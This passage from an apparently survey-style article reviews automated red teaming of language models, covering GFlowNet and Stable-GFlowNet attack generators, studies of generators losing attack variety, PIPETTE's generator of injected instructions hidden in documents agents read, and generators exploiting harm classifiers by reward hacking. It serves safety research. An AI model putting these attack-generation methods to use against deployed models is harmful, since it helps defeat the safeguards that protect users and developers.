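Beutel and colleagues' generator takes its previous attempts as input and can learn a general rule for producing something different from them, whereas Hong and colleagues' generator does not receive the history that determines its novelty reward, so it can adapt only through changes to its parameters.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, replaces the goal of maximising reward. It is trained to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward:

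$$\pi(x) = \frac{R(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x'} R(x').$$

In the two-prompt example, it should write A with probability $0.6/1.1 \approx 55\%$ and B with probability 45%. According to Kwon and colleagues, Lee and colleagues first applied this idea to red teaming in 2024. They minimised the trajectory-balance loss,

$$\big(\log Z_\theta + \log \pi_\theta(x) - \log R(x)\big)^2,$$

which is zero for every prompt when the generator matches the target. The difficulty is $Z$, a sum over all possible prompts. Training has to estimate it along with everything else, and Kwon and colleagues blame poor estimates for unstable training and collapse.

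They remove $Z$ by comparing prompts in pairs. If the generator matches the target, then $\log \pi(x) - \log R(x)$ equals $-\log Z$ for every prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one prompt's value from another's. The new loss is

$$\left( \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x_1)}{\pi_\theta(x_2)} - \log \frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)} \right)^2.$$

A generator that writes A 90% of the time has a loss of $(\log 9 - \log 1.2)^2 \approx 4.1$ on the pair, and the loss would be zero if it wrote A about 55% of the time. Training skips pairs with nearly equal rewards, because randomness in the victim's replies may explain the difference.

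Sampling in proportion to reward can favour low-reward text when there is enough of it, a problem that maximisation mostly avoids. Suppose there are 1,000 effective prompts with a reward of 0.9 each and a million strings of gibberish with a reward of 0.2 each. The total reward is 900 for the effective prompts and 200,000 for the gibberish, so a perfectly trained GFlowNet would generate gibberish 99.6% of the time. Kwon and colleagues report that toxicity classifiers give gibberish scores of about 0.2 to 0.3. When they used the classifier's score as the whole reward, neither loss produced any successful attacks.

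The usual remedy is to multiply the reward by the prompt's probability under the pretrained model, which plays the same part as a KL penalty. Kwon and colleagues use a gate instead. They find the least likely tokens in the prompt, average their log-probabilities, and set the reward to zero if the average is too low. A few nonsensical tokens are then enough to disqualify a prompt, while an unusual but fluent one keeps its full reward. These are the numbers of distinct groups of successful attacks, out of 1,024 prompts:

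| Reward | Trajectory-balance loss | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier score alone | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplied by pretrained model's probability | 14 | 20 |
| Zero if total log-probability is too low | 65 | 78 |
| Zero if least likely tokens are too unlikely | 67 | 108 |

The change in the fluency rule made more difference than the pairwise loss, which the paper presents as its main contribution. The rule change raised the count from 14 to 67 with the old loss, and the pairwise loss then raised it to 108. Skipping pairs with similar rewards brought it to 121.

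Kwon and colleagues also compared the full method with others, averaging over three trials. The generators they trained and the victim model each had 1.5 billion parameters. The last column shows the number of successes divided by the number of groups.

| Method | Success rate | Distinct groups | Successes per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.7% | 3 | 313 |
| PPO with novelty rewards | 36.8% | 4 | 94 |
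| GFlowNet, trajectory balance | 93.8% | 18 | 54 |
| Search over a grid of topics and styles | 66.1% | 33 | 21 |
| Larger generator trained on other victims | 7.4% | 75 | 1 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 | 7 |

PPO and Stable-GFlowNet have almost the same success rate, but PPO's successful attacks fell into three groups and Stable-GFlowNet's into 134. The larger generator succeeded only 75 times, and every success formed its own group. The number of successes limits how many groups it can find, so with ten times as many prompts it might well find more than Stable-GFlowNet, whereas PPO would probably keep finding the same three.

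Stable-GFlowNet's prompts also worked on models it had not trained against. The success rate was about 15% on two of them, though it varied widely between trials on one. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the rate was presumably 51%. The paper lists it as 0.51 under a percentage heading, but 0.51% of 1,024 prompts is only about five, too few to form the reported 90 groups.

### Tracking the loss of variety

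Two studies from November 2026 tracked the loss of variety update by update. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), a 14-billion-parameter generator wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests before every update. A classifier judged the victim model's replies, and the reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with a small KL penalty in the loss. After every second generator update, the victim trained on the attacks that had worked. Tava ran this three times, with 24 generator updates per run.

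After each update, the generator also wrote eight attacks for each of 26 requests that it had not trained on. Let $d_b(u)$ be the average cosine distance between the sentence vectors of the attacks for request $b$ after update $u$. Attack diversity retention compares these distances with those of the untrained generator:

$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}.$$

A value of 0.75 means the generator has lost a quarter of its original spread. Before training, Tava decided to count a reduction only if the whole 95% confidence interval was below 0.75 and the attacks remained effective.

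Variety rose at first in two of the runs, to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting level. In the three runs, it first fell below 0.75 of that level after updates 12, 10 and 11, and ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. All three runs met the full criterion only at the last of three scheduled checks. Meanwhile, the share of requests for which the first attack worked rose from 0–4% to 58–85%. One family of strategies accounted for 14% of successes in the first three updates and 63% in the last three.

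Part of the fall comes from length, because the attacks grew longer during training and longer texts tend to have more similar vectors. Comparing attacks of similar length gives 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, with intervals that reach above 0.75. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing interim results, which makes the original intervals look more precise than they are. The direction of the change still seems clear, since every length-matched interval at the final check lies below 1.

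*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) looks for the cause of the loss of variety. It compares the original procedure with one in which the victim never changes and one in which the generator learns at half the rate. Each version ran once, for 24 updates.

| | Victim updated | Victim fixed | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 updates | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.995 |
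| ADR after 24 updates | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| First update with ADR below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Attacks succeeding after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

One possible cause of the narrowing was that the victim learns to resist most attacks, leaving the generator with only a few that work. The narrowing does not require this, because variety also fell when the victim was fixed. Tava concludes that updating the victim delays the narrowing by about six updates. That figure is shaky, because the three earlier runs also updated the victim and crossed the threshold after 10 to 12 updates, about when the fixed-victim run did. Even the two new runs, which had identical settings up to the second update, had diverged by then, to 0.92 and 1.07.

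Tava identifies the reward, which is given only for success, as the most likely cause of the loss of variety. In all 72 updates of the three earlier runs, the successful attacks were more alike than the attacks as a whole. Attacks that resembled a success from the previous round also succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled a failure. Training on successes therefore narrows the range of attacks the generator produces, and the next round's successes come from that narrower range. By the end of the run with an updated victim model, more than 80% of the attacks began with the same four words.

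This effect may be stronger because training scales each attack's advantage by the spread of rewards among the 16 attacks for the same request. If one attack in 16 succeeds, its advantage is about +3.9, so training strongly reinforces whichever strategy works first. If 15 succeed, each gets only +0.26, but the one that failed gets −3.9, which strongly discourages any alternative that works less reliably. This fits Tava's records, in which attacks with the common opening had positive average advantages in the middle of training, and attacks without it had clearly negative ones later. Rare successes cannot fully explain the loss of variety, though, since it continued after requests with a single success had almost stopped contributing.

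These are only associations, because Tava did not train a generator with a different reward, which would be the direct test, or measure whether an update made particular attacks more likely. The study makes some other explanations less plausible. The program trained on a random selection of at most 512 attacks per update, but this selection was as varied as the full set, so it probably didn't cause the loss of variety. Unusually large updates can't be the main cause, because the run at half the learning rate had none before variety started to fall.

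### New wording for old strategies

Tava also measured variety by comparing the three-word sequences in attacks on the same request. This measure stayed between 98% and 104% of its early value, while the distance between sentence vectors fell by almost half. The attacks shared few exact phrases beyond their openings, so a reward based on word overlap would have done little to correct the loss of variety.

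*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined two generators that write instructions to be hidden in documents an AI agent reads. Both already had some protection against collapse, one through a reward for differences in text and the other through a bonus for randomness. The study found that a generator can earn such rewards by rephrasing its attacks or adding irrelevant text while still using the same few strategies.

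To see past the wording, they had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, then reduced the descriptions to a small dictionary of strategies. Another language model scored how fully the dictionary explains a new attack, from 0 to 1. If a generator keeps finding new strategies, a dictionary built from its attacks should explain other people's attacks better and better. For the two existing generators, the score levelled off early or even declined. He and colleagues' own generator receives an extra reward of

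$$r_{\text{cov}} = \text{success} \times \big(1 - E(x)\big),$$

where $E(x)$ is the score for its attack under the current dictionary. A failed attack gets nothing for being unusual, which removes the incentive to write nonsense. Against one victim, the dictionary from this generator reached a score of about 0.60 on the outside attacks, compared with about 0.20 for the generator with the text-difference reward. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it trained on the same kind of score.

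### What a success rate says about coverage

A generator's success rate is the share of its prompts that make the victim model fail. Its coverage is the share of the victim's faults that those prompts reveal, and nobody knows how many faults there are. Success rate can rise while coverage falls. Suppose a victim has 50 faults, and an untrained generator triggers each of them equally often, with a total success rate of 3.7%. Ten thousand prompts would produce 370 failures, which would almost certainly include all 50 faults. With the same number of prompts, a trained generator that had settled on three of the faults and had a success rate of 42% would produce 4,200 failures and miss the other 47 faults. Real faults are not equally easy to trigger, and a trained generator may be the only practical way to find the rare ones, but its success rate alone doesn't show whether it has found them.

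A generator can also raise its success rate by avoiding difficult subjects. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, a 2023 study of attacks over several rounds of conversation, found that generators tended to abandon topics on which they rarely succeeded for easier ones. Fixed goals prevent this, but they guarantee coverage only of the goals. By the end of Tava's runs, at least one of eight attacks worked for each of the 26 requests, but the range of ways to attack them had shrunk.

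A more direct test of coverage is to train the victim on one generator's attacks and then attack it with another's. Kwon and colleagues did this by teaching the victim to refuse. After training on attacks from the older GFlowNet, the victim still failed on 22.5% of Stable-GFlowNet's prompts. After training on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks, it failed on 0.03% of the older GFlowNet's. Both generators had originally succeeded more than 92% of the time, so their success rates gave no hint of this difference. (A victim that refused everything would also pass, so the test needs a check on harmless requests.)

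He and colleagues' results also point this way, but the evidence is weaker. One of the two existing generators compromised 69% of the training tasks and the other 33%. He and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one victim on each generator's attacks. Under new attacks, the victim trained against the more successful generator failed on 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for the other victim. The more successful generator also led to a weaker victim in two of the three other comparisons. But the test had only 40 tasks, so the largest gap is 19 failures against 11, and the other three gaps are one or two tasks each.

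When a generator finds no failures, Perez and colleagues treat this as evidence of low risk only on the kinds of prompt that the generator wrote. They also warn that a language model is biased in which topics and groups of people it mentions, so some subjects may hardly appear even among hundreds of thousands of questions.

### Exploiting the harm classifier

The gibberish scores are one clear case of a generator exploiting a harm classifier. Fluency checks can remove gibberish, but they don't help when a fluent prompt gets a harmless reply that the classifier wrongly labels as harmful.

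Hong and colleagues' test of Llama 2, a chatbot that Meta had trained to avoid toxic replies, may contain such cases. Their generator found 196 prompts that led to replies the classifier labeled toxic. The paper's main text prints four of the replies, with toxicity scores from 51% to 94%. The highest-scoring reply politely tells the user that a language model cannot become a doctor. Another denies that college football is a real activity. One, which says that a cook has no personal life, might pass as demeaning, but the others are only strange. If this run generated 40,000 prompts, as the other instruction experiments did, 196 is about 0.5% of them, so a classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 200 could account for the whole result.

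Hong and colleagues also asked 16 people to provoke toxic replies from the same chatbot, and took their failure to score above 0.5 in 100 attempts as a sign of the strength of automated testing. The low scores may also reflect a difference in aims, since people try to provoke replies that are really toxic, while a generator is rewarded for any reply that scores well.

This problem should grow as victim models improve, because real failures will become rarer but false alarms may not. Perez and colleagues' classifier was 84.5% accurate on its test conversations, and it flagged 3.7% of the victim's replies. If it wrongly flagged 2% of harmless replies, those errors would make up more than half of the 18,444 failures it found. When there are many false alarms, they recommend having other classifiers or people check the flagged replies. A classifier can also miss real failures, and because the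 generator gets no reward for those, training steers it away from them.

The classifier may also contribute to the loss of variety. Tava found that some attacks kept succeeding more often than others even when the victim was held fixed, but could not tell whether the victim was weaker against them or the classifier was more likely to label the victim's replies harmful. Neither study used a second classifier or had humans check the labels. Some of the strategies the generators converged on could therefore reflect bias in the classifier.
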